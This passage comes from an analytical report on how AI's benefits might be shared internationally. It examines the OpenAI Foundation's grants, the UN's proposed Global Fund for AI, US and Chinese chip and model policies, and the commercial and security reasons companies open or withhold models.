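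Some critics doubt that the foundation really controls the company. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he came back after virtually all the staff backed him, which on balance supports Weissman's view. When the deal closed, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, though a second was due to leave the company's board within a year.

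Not for Private Gain raised the narrower objection that, under the revised plan, the new company's directors would have no duty to put the mission above investors. The attorneys general fixed this for safety and security decisions, but not for decisions about money. If the board considered cheaper subscriptions for poor countries, for example, it could weigh the cost to shareholders.

### What the foundation has paid out

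The foundation first committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning defences against the harms AI may cause. Taylor set no date for spending it. In March 2026 OpenAI said that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. One billion dollars is less than 1% of the value of the foundation's stake in October 2025.

The OpenAI Foundation's community grants have gone to American groups. In December 2025 it gave $40.5 million to 208 groups across the United States, and later added $9.5 million, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced another $50 million in October 2026 for 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C.

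The medical money has a better chance of helping people elsewhere. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants to create and preserve scientific datasets, such as data on how the body absorbs small molecules. Researchers anywhere could use open data like this, but patients in Ethiopia would benefit only if someone turned it into a treatment they could afford.

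The only evidence for a running total of the OpenAI Foundation's grants is weak. It comes from *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026), an AI-generated article from a Chinese finance account that names no sources. The article puts grants at about $7.6 million in 2024 and $41 million in 2025, with roughly $1 billion approved since then and several hundred million dollars of that paid.

These sums are large for philanthropy but small compared with the cost of computing. The whole $25 billion commitment equals a third of what Google planned to spend on AI in 2025 alone.

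### Is free access already the sharing?

OpenAI responds that it was sharing AI's benefits long before the foundation had money. In December 2024, over 300 million people used ChatGPT each week, most of them for free. By May 2025, the company counted more than 500 million users, about one in sixteen people worldwide, and it told California that it ensured broad distribution of the benefits through free access.

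On this view, the cap did harm because it discouraged investment that would have bought chips to serve free users. In the letter OpenAI published, Altman wrote that making its services broadly available takes hundreds of billions of dollars and may eventually take trillions. He added that a shortage of computing capacity already forced the company to limit use and run its systems slowly.

Others go further than OpenAI and say that markets make benefit sharing unnecessary. Dennis and colleagues set out the evidence for this view, which is that the price of using a given model has fallen quickly, chips do more work per dollar, and most people don't need to train their own system to benefit from AI.

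The argument is weakest for paid use at scale. When other software uses an AI company's model, the company charges by the token, a chunk of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. In January 2025, sending a million tokens to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones, and getting a million back cost about $18. That was about 9% of a month's GDP per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia. A 90% price cut would lower those shares to 0.9% and 1.7%.

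One person rarely needs a million tokens of answers a month, but a small business might need far more. For example, a start-up with a farming-advice app and 1,000 users, each using 100,000 tokens a month, would pay $1,800 a month at the January 2025 price. That is about nine times India's monthly GDP per head, or seventeen times Ethiopia's. At a tenth of the price it would pay $180, which many start-ups could afford. Falling prices therefore remove much of the need for a subsidy, provided that they reach models good enough for the job.

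Free users did not always get the best models. In January 2025, using o1, then OpenAI's advanced reasoning model, required the $20 subscription. Free access may also not last. Dennis and colleagues suspect that AI companies are pricing low to win customers, as new entrants often do, which would give them a reason to charge more later. Nobody has a contractual right to free ChatGPT, whereas OpenAI's investors had accepted the profit cap in signed agreements.

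Free access also lets people use AI without giving them a share of its income. If a company in Manila replaces its call-centre staff with a chatbot, the workers can use the same chatbot to help with job applications, but it doesn't replace their wages. The nonprofit could have used its claim on profits above the cap to replace lost wages, if there had been any such profits and its board had chosen to spend them that way.

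### Taxes and public stakes

OpenAI has since looked to governments to spread the gains from AI. It published new principles in April 2026. According to index.vn, a website of uncertain reliability, they contain fewer commitments by OpenAI and more suggestions for others, including that governments consider new economic structures.

A tax on AI profits or a national wealth fund holding AI shares would be a structure of that kind. Most of the money from a wealth fund would stay in the country, a drawback O'Keefe and colleagues also saw in a national tax. Anthropic had not said whether its planned 5% fund would reach anyone outside the United States.

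Dennis and colleagues describe one version, an "AI Growth Bond", in which a public body buys shares in AI companies and pays out the dividends. If a group of governments ran it jointly, it could pay people in many countries. The fund would grow as AI companies grew, so it would have the most to pay out when AI was disrupting the most jobs. It would not depend on a company's generosity or on its board keeping an old promise. But the governments would have to buy the shares first, and 1% of OpenAI would have cost about $5 billion at the October 2025 valuation.

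## The UN's proposed Global Fund for AI

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has been asking governments to pay into a common fund, which they could do without first buying shares in AI companies. His proposed Global Fund for AI would give the least prepared countries enough computing power, data and skilled people to start using AI for their own purposes. By late November 2026, nobody appeared to have pledged any money to it.

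### Two years of recommendations

The proposal comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose 39 members included technology executives, officials and academics. The fund was meant to "put a floor under the AI divide", so that every country would have some minimum ability to adapt and use AI. Governments and private donors would pay into the fund, and it would be governed independently, according to Capacity Media's *UN experts propose global AI framework to foster equitable development*.

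In the same month, September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on technology policy. Instead of creating the fund, they asked Guterres to consult potential contributors and come back with "innovative voluntary financing options", so no state would owe anything. The UN's progress page, *Objective 5.9*, lists one milestone for this request, the submission of a report, and marks it as completed.

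Guterres submitted that report, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), in July as document A/79/966. The following month, the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms Promoting International Cooperation*, but it did not set up the fund. In a speech on the United Nations website, Guterres then promised consultations with governments and possible funders.

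Guterres set the target at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, when he asked for $3 billion and pointed out that this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). In July he told governments in Geneva that he would "shortly" send the Assembly his recommendations for the fund (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). In Shanghai on 17 July he was still promising them soon (Berker, 2026). By 23 November he was telling a summit in Barbados that he had proposed the fund (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). The Assembly does not appear to have taken any decision on it.

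Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to find the donors. The next obvious occasion to seek them is the second Global Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

Guterres also invited countries to nominate centres for a network that shares AI training and expertise, and this has moved faster than the fund. More than 20 countries had done so by July, and WAM counted 27 centres by November. A government can nominate an institute it already pays for, which is much easier than finding new money.

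### What the money would buy

In the 2025 report, Guterres sorts countries into five tiers of readiness for AI and matches each tier to the kind of funding its countries could attract.

| Tier | Typical situation | Likely source of money |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Unreliable internet and electricity, few specialists, usually no national AI strategy | Domestic revenue, aid, philanthropy |
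| 1, "AI experimenters" | Pilot projects and basic computing in universities or government | Domestic revenue, aid, philanthropy |
| 2 and 3, "AI ready" and "AI-enabled" | National data centres or platforms, start-ups, wider use | Development banks and public-private mixtures |
| 4, "AI developers" | Trains large models at home | Private shares and loans |

The fund would concentrate on tier 0, where returns are too low for the risk to attract private investors. Many of these countries have not decided what they want from AI. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, compared with 59% of all UN members.

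Guterres defines the goal as a "minimum irreducible" capacity of some computing power, useful local data, trained people and ready-made models they can adapt. A country at that level could, for example, build a crop-disease tool in a local language on top of an open-weight model, but it could not train a competitor to ChatGPT. He puts the initial cost at $1 billion to $3 billion and expects that money to move a first group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years.

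The fund would provide little money per country. Guterres expects the recipients to come mostly from the 92 least developed, landlocked and small island states. An equal split among them would give each between $11 million and $33 million, less than half the cost of the computing for one GPT-4 training run. That might pay for a modest computing centre and a few years of training courses. If the fund started with a smaller group, each country would get more.

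Donors would sit on the steering committee along with UN agencies and representatives of recipients. Independent panels would assess the projects, and the fund would publish who paid and what it decided. It would close once it had met its goals. These are sensible measures for reassuring donors who fear waste or an institution that never closes.

Guterres also has reason to argue that existing promises leave gaps. An African summit resolved in 2025 to create a $60 billion AI fund, and the European Union launched €200 billion of AI investment. But several recent announcements did not identify a source of funding. Even if the African fund reached every country on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing.

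### A few hundredths of a per cent

Guterres suggests that, besides ordinary donations, the fund could receive 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of "relevant technology transactions" from a group of large technology platforms. He doesn't say which transactions count, so any estimate of how much this would raise depends on an assumption about which ones do.

| Value of transactions covered in a year | Raised at 0.01% | Raised at 0.05% |
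|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $100 million | $500 million |
| $6 trillion | $600 million | $3 billion |
| $30 trillion | $3 billion | $15 billion |

The contribution on a $20 purchase would be between 0.2 cents and 1 cent. Guterres calls this "virtually imperceptible to customers or shareholders", and he is right about customers.

The contribution could be large enough for shareholders to notice. Suppose a payments company handles $1 trillion of purchases and keeps 1% as its fee, which gives it $10 billion in revenue. The contribution would take $100 million to $500 million, or 1% to 5% of revenue. If a fifth of revenue is profit, that is 5% to 25% of the company's profit. A firm that sells its own software would lose a far smaller share of its revenue, because it keeps the whole price of what it sells. The members of the group would therefore argue over what the contribution should be based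 on before they argued over the rate, and any platform that stayed out would pay nothing.

Guterres cites two precedents. One is the universal service funds that many countries use to extend telephone and internet access. The other is the charge on airline tickets that supports Unitaid, an agency that helps bring new medicines and tests to poorer countries. According to the United Nations report, the ticket charge has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006.

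Governments generally made both of these compulsory. France, the main contributor to the ticket charge, taxes every passenger who leaves a French airport, so airlines can't undercut each other by not collecting it. Guterres wants donations instead, which would remove that protection. Even the compulsory version took almost two decades to raise $2.5 billion, which is less than his target for AI.

### The health funds as a model

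The proposed fund's name recalls the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion in over 100 countries since 2002, or about $2.8 billion a year. Guterres is seeking roughly what the health fund spends in a year.

The health fund started quickly. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, called for it in April 2001, the G8 countries promised $1.3 billion that July, and it opened in January 2002. An epidemic was killing millions of people a year, effective drugs existed, and voters in donor countries were demanding action. The diseases could also spread to donors' own populations. The United States later capped its contribution by law at a third of the total, so every $2 from other donors can bring in $1 from the United States. This eases the free-riding problem in the five-donor example, because each donor's payment can now attract additional money.

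The fund ties its payments to results. Countries design their own programmes, independent specialists review them, and an inspector general looks for misuse. Guterres's proposed AI fund would adapt this model by paying countries when they reach agreed milestones.

AI milestones are harder to choose than health ones. A health ministry can count malaria cases or people on treatment, but the things an AI programme can easily count, such as strategies written and courses completed, may change nothing for a farmer or a patient. One success Guterres cites is a German training scheme in which over 87% of graduates "implemented national AI strategies" within 18 months, but a donor can't tell from that figure whether anyone's life improved. Payment by results may also penalise tier 0 countries, which are the most likely to miss a deadline because of power cuts. Guterres keeps ordinary grants in the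 proposal because they let recipients plan ahead.

#### Borrowing against future aid

He also wants to copy a scheme that raises money early, the International Finance Facility for Immunisation, which helps fund Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. Donor governments sign legally binding promises to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank, as treasury manager, turns those promises into bonds and sells them to investors. Gavi gets the proceeds immediately, and the donors' yearly payments go to the bondholders. The United Nations report says this nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years.

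For AI the sums might look like this. If governments together promised $221 million a year for 20 years, and investors wanted 4% interest, the promises would be worth

$221 million × (1 − 1.04⁻²⁰) ÷ 0.04 ≈ $3 billion

on the day of the sale. Ten donors could share that at about $22 million a year each. They would pay $4.4 billion in total, so the bonds bring money forward at a price and don't add to it.

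The bonds would make the promise much easier for recipients to trust, because a donor that changed its mind would still owe the money. Of the options Guterres describes, only this one carries a clear legal duty to pay. But it suits vaccines better than data-centre chips, which become outdated within a few years, while donors would still be paying for them in year 20. Buildings and power connections last long enough to justify such a loan.

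Guterres also proposes debt swaps. A lender cancels, say, $50 million of a country's debt, and the country spends that amount on AI at home instead. If the country would have repaid the debt, the lender gives up that repayment. Otherwise, the lender gives up very little, and the country has to find $50 million that it didn't have.

#### What the donors did last time

Even the health funds now struggle to raise what they ask for. At the Global Fund's periodic pledging summit in November 2025, donors pledged $11.34 billion against a target of $18 billion. Gavi had secured a little over $9 billion towards an $11.9 billion budget at its summit that June, where the US health secretary said his government would stop contributing.

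Aid budgets were falling at the same time. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in July 2025, and Britain decided to cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. The Global Fund's shortfall at its summit was more than twice the $3 billion that Guterres wants for AI. A minister with less to spend would probably struggle to justify putting a new AI fund ahead of malaria drugs.

### Who supports it

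The United States has the most to give of any government and has objected most clearly. The Assembly set up the scientific panel by consensus in August 2025, but the United States strongly objected when the Assembly voted on the panel's 40 members in February 2026, according to Newsday (2026). In September President Trump told the Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

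None of these statements was about the fund, which would have no authority over any AI company. An American official could oppose global regulation and still support paying for computers in Malawi. But the United States has also cut its UN funding and left several UN agencies, according to Cyprus Mail's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026), so it is unlikely to put new money into a UN fund. The administration was meanwhile willing to discuss AI incidents directly with China, in a deal where it could choose its partner and the terms.

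China took the opposite position to Washington at the Security Council. It also nominated a centre for the UN's training network, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). This has cost China little so far, and it has its own AI cooperation organisation to support.

European leaders want both international rules for AI and AI industries of their own. President Macron told the Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, and that France meant to compete at the frontier. That position fits with what poorer countries want, but it also means European governments have an expensive project to fund at home.

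Many developing countries ask for more than access to AI built elsewhere. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies set up regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's closing text urged all of these groups to invest more. A regional pool could make a small fund go further, since ten countries sharing one well-run computing centre need fewer engineers than if each ran its own.

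Companies have said little about the fund itself. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the same summit that AI needed to spread faster in the global South, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Microsoft sells cloud computing, so it would gain customers if that happened.

Guterres suggests that the UN match companies with countries that need help. The companies would provide computing credits or training at or below cost in return for access to new markets and skilled workers. Businesses are more likely to contribute services than cash, because providing their own service may win them a customer for years, while cash given to a common fund may end up paying for a rival's service. However, countries that accept this help lose self-determination, because leaving the provider is expensive once the free credits run out.

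### What supporters have paid

The New Delhi summit where Guterres asked for $3 billion also produced the New Delhi Declaration, which 86 countries endorsed. None of them appears to have announced a contribution to his fund. He had argued that they should pay because wider use of AI benefits everyone, including the businesses that build it. But countries would share in that benefit whether or not they contributed, so each has an incentive to let others pay.

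The best available measure of what governments will pay is the smaller Digital Cooperation Fund, which the UN launched in 2023 to support work on AI governance, open-source software and digital public services. Its annual report, *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), lists every donor. By March 2026 they had committed a total of $8.6 million, about 0.3% of the AI fund's target. The largest commitment was $2 million and the smallest was under $20,000.

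| Type of donor | Names |
|---|---|
| Governments | Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, United Arab Emirates |
| Philanthropies | Co-Develop, Gates Foundation, Omidyar Network |
| AI companies | None |

Neither the United States nor China is on the list. Six of the nine governments are European.

The Digital Cooperation Fund is an imperfect guide to what donors would give an AI fund. It mostly pays for meetings, standards and coordination, and donors might give more to a fund that bought computers. Some governments may also be waiting for the Assembly to decide how the AI fund would work before they promise anything. But the Digital Cooperation Fund, though small, was still seeking donations to bring delegates from developing countries to the Global Dialogue, and that travel costs very little by the AI industry's standards.

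Fear of helping a rival can't explain much of why the Global Fund for AI has stalled. Basic computing centres in the poorest countries would not change who leads in AI, so under Justen's distinction the fund clearly shares benefits rather than power. The amount isn't a serious obstacle either. Guterres said in Geneva that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and the fund's $3 billion is about 0.6% of that. Free riding and shrinking aid budgets are the likelier explanations.

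## How the United States and China share AI selectively

Neither the United States nor China appears to have offered any money to the UN's fund. Both supply AI directly to countries they choose, which lets each exclude its rival.

Suppose an American official must decide whether a company may sell 10,000 advanced chips to a foreign buyer. The official values the sale at $250 million, counting both profit and influence, and puts the loss at $2 billion if the chips help a rival's army or its leading AI companies. With these invented numbers, the sale is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is below 250 ÷ 2,000, or 12.5%. A sale to a close ally would easily meet that test, but a sale to a country with weak customs checks might not, unless the country lowers the risk by letting inspectors count the chips.

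Refusing a sale also has a cost, because the buyer may go to the rival's suppliers. If the official estimates that cost at $150 million, the sale is worth making if the risk is no more than 20% (400 ÷ 2,000). Competition therefore makes a state more willing to share AI, but only with countries that its rival could win over.

The size of the possible loss matters most. If the official decides that AI has become more important to military power and raises the estimated loss from $2 billion to $5 billion, the limit falls from 20% to 8%. Dennis and colleagues similarly expect sharing to be most contentious when AI is most strategically important.

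### American chip controls

The United States began its restrictions in 2019 by putting Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, on a list of firms to which Americans may not export without a licence. In 2022, citing national security, it limited China's ability to buy or make advanced AI chips, as InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) recounts. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the machinery for chip factories, helped enforce the limits.

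Controls aimed at one country can be bypassed, because a trader in a third country can buy chips and resell them, or a Chinese company can rent time in a data centre abroad. In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration responded with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule covering almost the whole world. It sorted destinations into three groups, with limits measured in chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for AI training.

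| Destination | Advanced chips allowed |
|---|---|
| The United States' 18 closest partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan | No national cap |
| Most other countries, including India, Switzerland and Kenya | About 50,000 per country up to 2027, or about 100,000 if the government signed a security agreement |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | Effectively none |

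The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the strongest closed models, while leaving open-weight models alone.

The caps would barely have affected the poorest countries. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. An equal split of the UN's fund might give each country $33 million at best, which would buy 1,100 chips at roughly $30,000 each. The caps would mainly have limited countries rich or large enough to want huge data centres, such as India, Poland and the Gulf states.

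In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department objected that the rule burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by ranking them in a second tier. The controls on China remained.

After the withdrawal, the United States decided who could buy chips by negotiating with each government instead of following a published table. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Both countries had promised to invest hundreds of billions of dollars or more in the United States. In mid-2026 a headline alongside MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* linked a further easing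 for the UAE to its support in the conflict with Iran. If that link is right, the UAE got its chips partly in return for military help, which few poor countries could offer.

### Whole packages for partners

The Trump administration also decided to promote exports, and an executive order of July 2025 created a programme for "full-stack" packages. In each package, a group of companies offers a foreign customer chips and data-centre equipment, data preparation, models, security, and applications for uses such as farming or health care. The companies propose a package and name the countries they want to sell it to. If the government selects it, they can seek federal loans, loan guarantees and other support.

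The order openly states that the US government wants other countries to use American AI so that they depend less on AI from its adversaries. This aim fits poorly with the motive of self-determination, but it leaves little opportunity for free riding.

A package sold at the market price is ordinary trade. A cheap American loan that makes the purchase possible is a form of sharing, though the buyer still has to repay it. The programme is therefore most useful to countries with some money or credit, and offers least to those in Guterres's lowest tier.

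A package could still help a ministry with few specialists, which may find it easier to buy a working system than to assemble one. But replacing any part later means making the other parts work with a new supplier's product.

### Older chips for China

For sales to China, the official in the example doesn't need to consider leakage, because the buyer is the rival. The sale makes sense only if the money and the benefit of keeping Chinese customers outweigh the full harm. Selling a weaker chip is one way to make that possible, because it does less harm.

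American policy on selling AI chips to China has moved back and forth. In April 2025 the government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had designed to stay within earlier export limits. That summer it agreed to allow H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the United States. The rules that followed in January 2026 required the chips to be tested in the United States and limited shipments to half of what American customers had received.

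Supporters of these sales argue that Chinese developers who keep using Nvidia's chips will keep writing software for them. Opponents answer that Chinese AI companies are shortest of computing power, and that they can still train strong models with large numbers of older chips.

Permission to sell chips to China did not restore Nvidia's business there. According to InfoCom, Nvidia stated in its annual report that it was in effect shut out of China's data-centre market by the end of its 2026 financial year, in January. It added that its absence had helped competitors build larger communities of customers and developers. Nvidia has an interest in making this argument, but at a Shanghai conference that July, Huawei was showing a system that links many of its own chips to train large models. In August Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter still assumed no data-centre revenue from China, according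 to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*. This was partly because Chinese regulators had reportedly discouraged companies from buying the chips. China, too, was willing to lose some computing power to avoid depending on its rival.

### China's AI cooperation organization

China has set up an international body of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it is based. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam also signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*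 (2026).

By November there were 38 founding members, and China became the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). SANA's *باكستان تنضم إلى منظمة عالمية في الذكاء الاصطناعي تقودها الصين* reports that Pakistan's foreign minister put the number at about 50, but he may have counted countries that had only expressed interest.

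WAICO has modest powers. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes a Council of members that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Neither account describes any authority over members' companies or any obligation on China to supply chips.

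WAICO does not appear to have published a budget either. The agreement refers to "joint contribution for shared benefit" but does not publicly settle who contributes how much. The clearest offer came the day after the signing, when President Xi Jinping announced 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries, and cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of South-East Asian Nations. If the 92 most vulnerable countries divided the places equally, each would get about 54, enough to help a small ministry, though the offer costs China little.

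China may gain much from the organization even if it spends little. Xi called it China's answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, sees it as part of a contest with the United States over who sets the world's norms for AI. If members adopt rules for data formats or testing that Chinese products already meet, Chinese suppliers will also have an advantage in selling to those governments.

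Common standards could help buyers too, because a country whose systems follow the same published formats can replace a Chinese model with an Indian or French one more cheaply. This benefit depends largely on whether the Council writes standards that any supplier can meet, and it had barely begun work by late 2026.

European critics worry more about politics. Ludovika, a Hungarian university's website, notes that statements about WAICO do not mention human rights, and that Serbia, a founding member, has received substantial Chinese investment. Analysts at CEIAS, a Central European research institute, judge China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far, but warn against dismissing it. Their judgment is fair, since WAICO has many signatures but no known budget. Still, it has attracted governments by offering them seats as founders, which costs China less than providing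 computing power would.

### Why companies give models away

Chinese companies have released strong models that anyone can download, which is more useful than sharing seats. In a September 2026 comparison cited by Xiaomi, the three leading open-weight models came from the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Zhipu and Moonshot, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*.

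Moonshot's model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers set during training. At one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a user needs at least 35 chips just to load the model. At $30,000 each, those chips cost about $1 million, before networking and power. A farming start-up could not afford that, but a government could, and it could then run the model for thousands of start-ups. A grant from the UN's fund would cover the chips several times over.

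Companies have commercial reasons to release models and software free. When Meta released its Llama 2 model in 2023, Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said, "Openness isn't altruism". Outside developers find faults and build tools, and the company uses their improvements in its own products. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told shareholders that wide use of PyTorch, Meta's software for building AI systems, had made it easier for the company to use other people's research.

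*Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024) examined 43 cases in which companies donated AI software to the non-profit Linux Foundation, using the companies' proposals and blog posts, a questionnaire and interviews. Companies wanted outside contributors, lower development costs and influence over industry standards. Handing control to a neutral body helped attract contributors, because outsiders are more willing to work on software that no single company owns. Individual developers inside the companies often pushed for the donation. The evidence concerns software and comes partly from the companies' own accounts, so it is only suggestive about AI models.

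An earlier study that Osborne cites found that the gains can be smaller than companies hope. After Meta transferred PyTorch to the foundation, total activity did not rise. Contributions from chip makers grew, but Meta's own fell significantly. This is still a good result for a company that wants others to share the development costs.

Giving a model away can also hurt a competitor that sells one. Meta earned its money from advertising, so a free Llama cost it few sales, while OpenAI had to charge for something similar. Meta could still withhold the model from its largest rivals, because the Llama 2 licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission. A state might similarly supply AI to everyone except its main competitor.

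Chinese companies probably have other reasons to release models for download. Foreign governments may hesitate to send their data to a service run from China, but they can run a downloaded model on their own machines. Customers who do this also supply the chips, which helps developers that American export controls have left short of them. If the chip shortage is one of the reasons, the controls have encouraged the kind of sharing that the United States finds hardest to contain.

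#### When companies stop

OpenAI is the best-known company to have changed its mind about sharing its work openly. It warned in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text-writing model, because of possible misuse, then released it that November after finding little evidence of harm. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an API. It said that selling access would pay for research, that small businesses could not run such a large model themselves, and that it could cut off anyone who misused the model.

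OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to keep its models closed, so outsiders cannot tell which was decisive. It released open-weight models again in August 2025, after Chinese ones had become popular, but kept its best models closed.

Meta moved in the same direction. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open. Muse Spark, which succeeded the Llama models in April 2026, came without downloadable weights, though Meta released another model, Muse Glimmer, openly that August. A company that hopes to earn money from its best model has much less reason to give it away. A country that builds on free models therefore relies on a business strategy that may change, although it can keep using the versions it already has.

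### Security as a reason to withhold

Some of the strongest models are now dangerous enough that their developers limit even paying customers' access. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would give the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, only to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests.

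The limit puts the people it leaves out at a disadvantage. A system that finds weaknesses in software can help a hospital repair them or a criminal exploit them. Hospitals in poorer countries run much of the same software with fewer specialists to defend it, so they have as much to gain from the withheld functions as anyone. If testers come mainly from rich countries, those countries will repair their systems first.

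Dennis and colleagues describe two ways in which wider access can raise risks. The first is misuse, since more people might use a capable system for surveillance or to develop a biological weapon. The harm would cross borders, and would probably be worst in countries with the fewest resources to respond. They regard the likelihood of such misuse as contested, but think that in the worst case the harm could outweigh all the benefits of sharing.

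The second is racing. If sharing brings more developers to the frontier, each may cut safety testing for fear of losing customers to a less careful rival. In Bova and colleagues' model, adding competitors usually made the race more dangerous in this way.

The racing argument applies mainly to helping a state or company that is already close to the frontier. A country that receives 1,000 chips for a crop-disease service does not become a competitor of OpenAI. Fear of a rival's gains is also strongest near the frontier, so an official worried about market share can easily cite safety, and may be worried about both.

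Clegg also rejected the misuse argument against open models. He said outside researchers find problems that a company team working alone would take much longer to notice. This is persuasive for ordinary faults, because the developer can fix them in the next version. It is less persuasive for a model that can help make a weapon, because a person who wants to do harm will keep the old version.

#### Sharing with less risk

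Much useful sharing avoids the problem. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting immediately with digital infrastructure and narrow applications for health care, farming or public services. A tool that reads chest X-rays, for example, has little military use.

For more capable systems, a supplier can share the use of the technology and keep some control over it:

- A developer can offer a model through an API, limit how far customers may modify it and refuse dangerous requests.
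- A cloud company can check what kind of work its customers are running, to make sure that nobody is using subsidised computing to train a high-risk model.
- Chip makers might one day build controls into the hardware, though this needs much more research.

A state could also share a version of a system without the functions most relevant to national security. Dennis and colleagues doubt that this would be easy, and the restricted version might be much less useful. Programming skill, for example, helps with both building a tax system and breaking into one.

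Each of these measures gives the supplier more control. If a cloud company in Virginia can see what a health ministry in Ghana is computing, the ministry has accepted foreign oversight in return for help. Poorer countries accepted similar oversight, through inspections, in exchange for civilian nuclear technology. Narrow applications and internet cables raise this problem much less, which is another reason to start with them.

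### What receiving countries want

Governments that joined WAICO mostly cited access and influence as their reasons. Kazakhstan wanted to share good practice, build its capacity and narrow the technology gap, according to Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*. According to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), Ethiopia's ministry of innovation presented membership as a sign of its commitment to international cooperation but did not say what it expected to receive.

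Iran's delegate told the organization's first summit that all countries should have fair and affordable access to computing power and models, and criticised technology restrictions, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. A Chinese supplier may be the only large one available to a country that US controls exclude. Russia joined partly as a seller. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that taking part would help promote Russian products abroad, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*.

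None of this removes the problem of dependence. Dennis and colleagues describe how a frontier state could restrict a technology that would otherwise spread through trade, then offer to lift the restriction in exchange for concessions. The diffusion rule came close to this. It capped chip sales to countries that had been buying fairly freely and offered to double the cap for governments that signed a security agreement. A supplier can also threaten to cut off a country that has come to rely on it.

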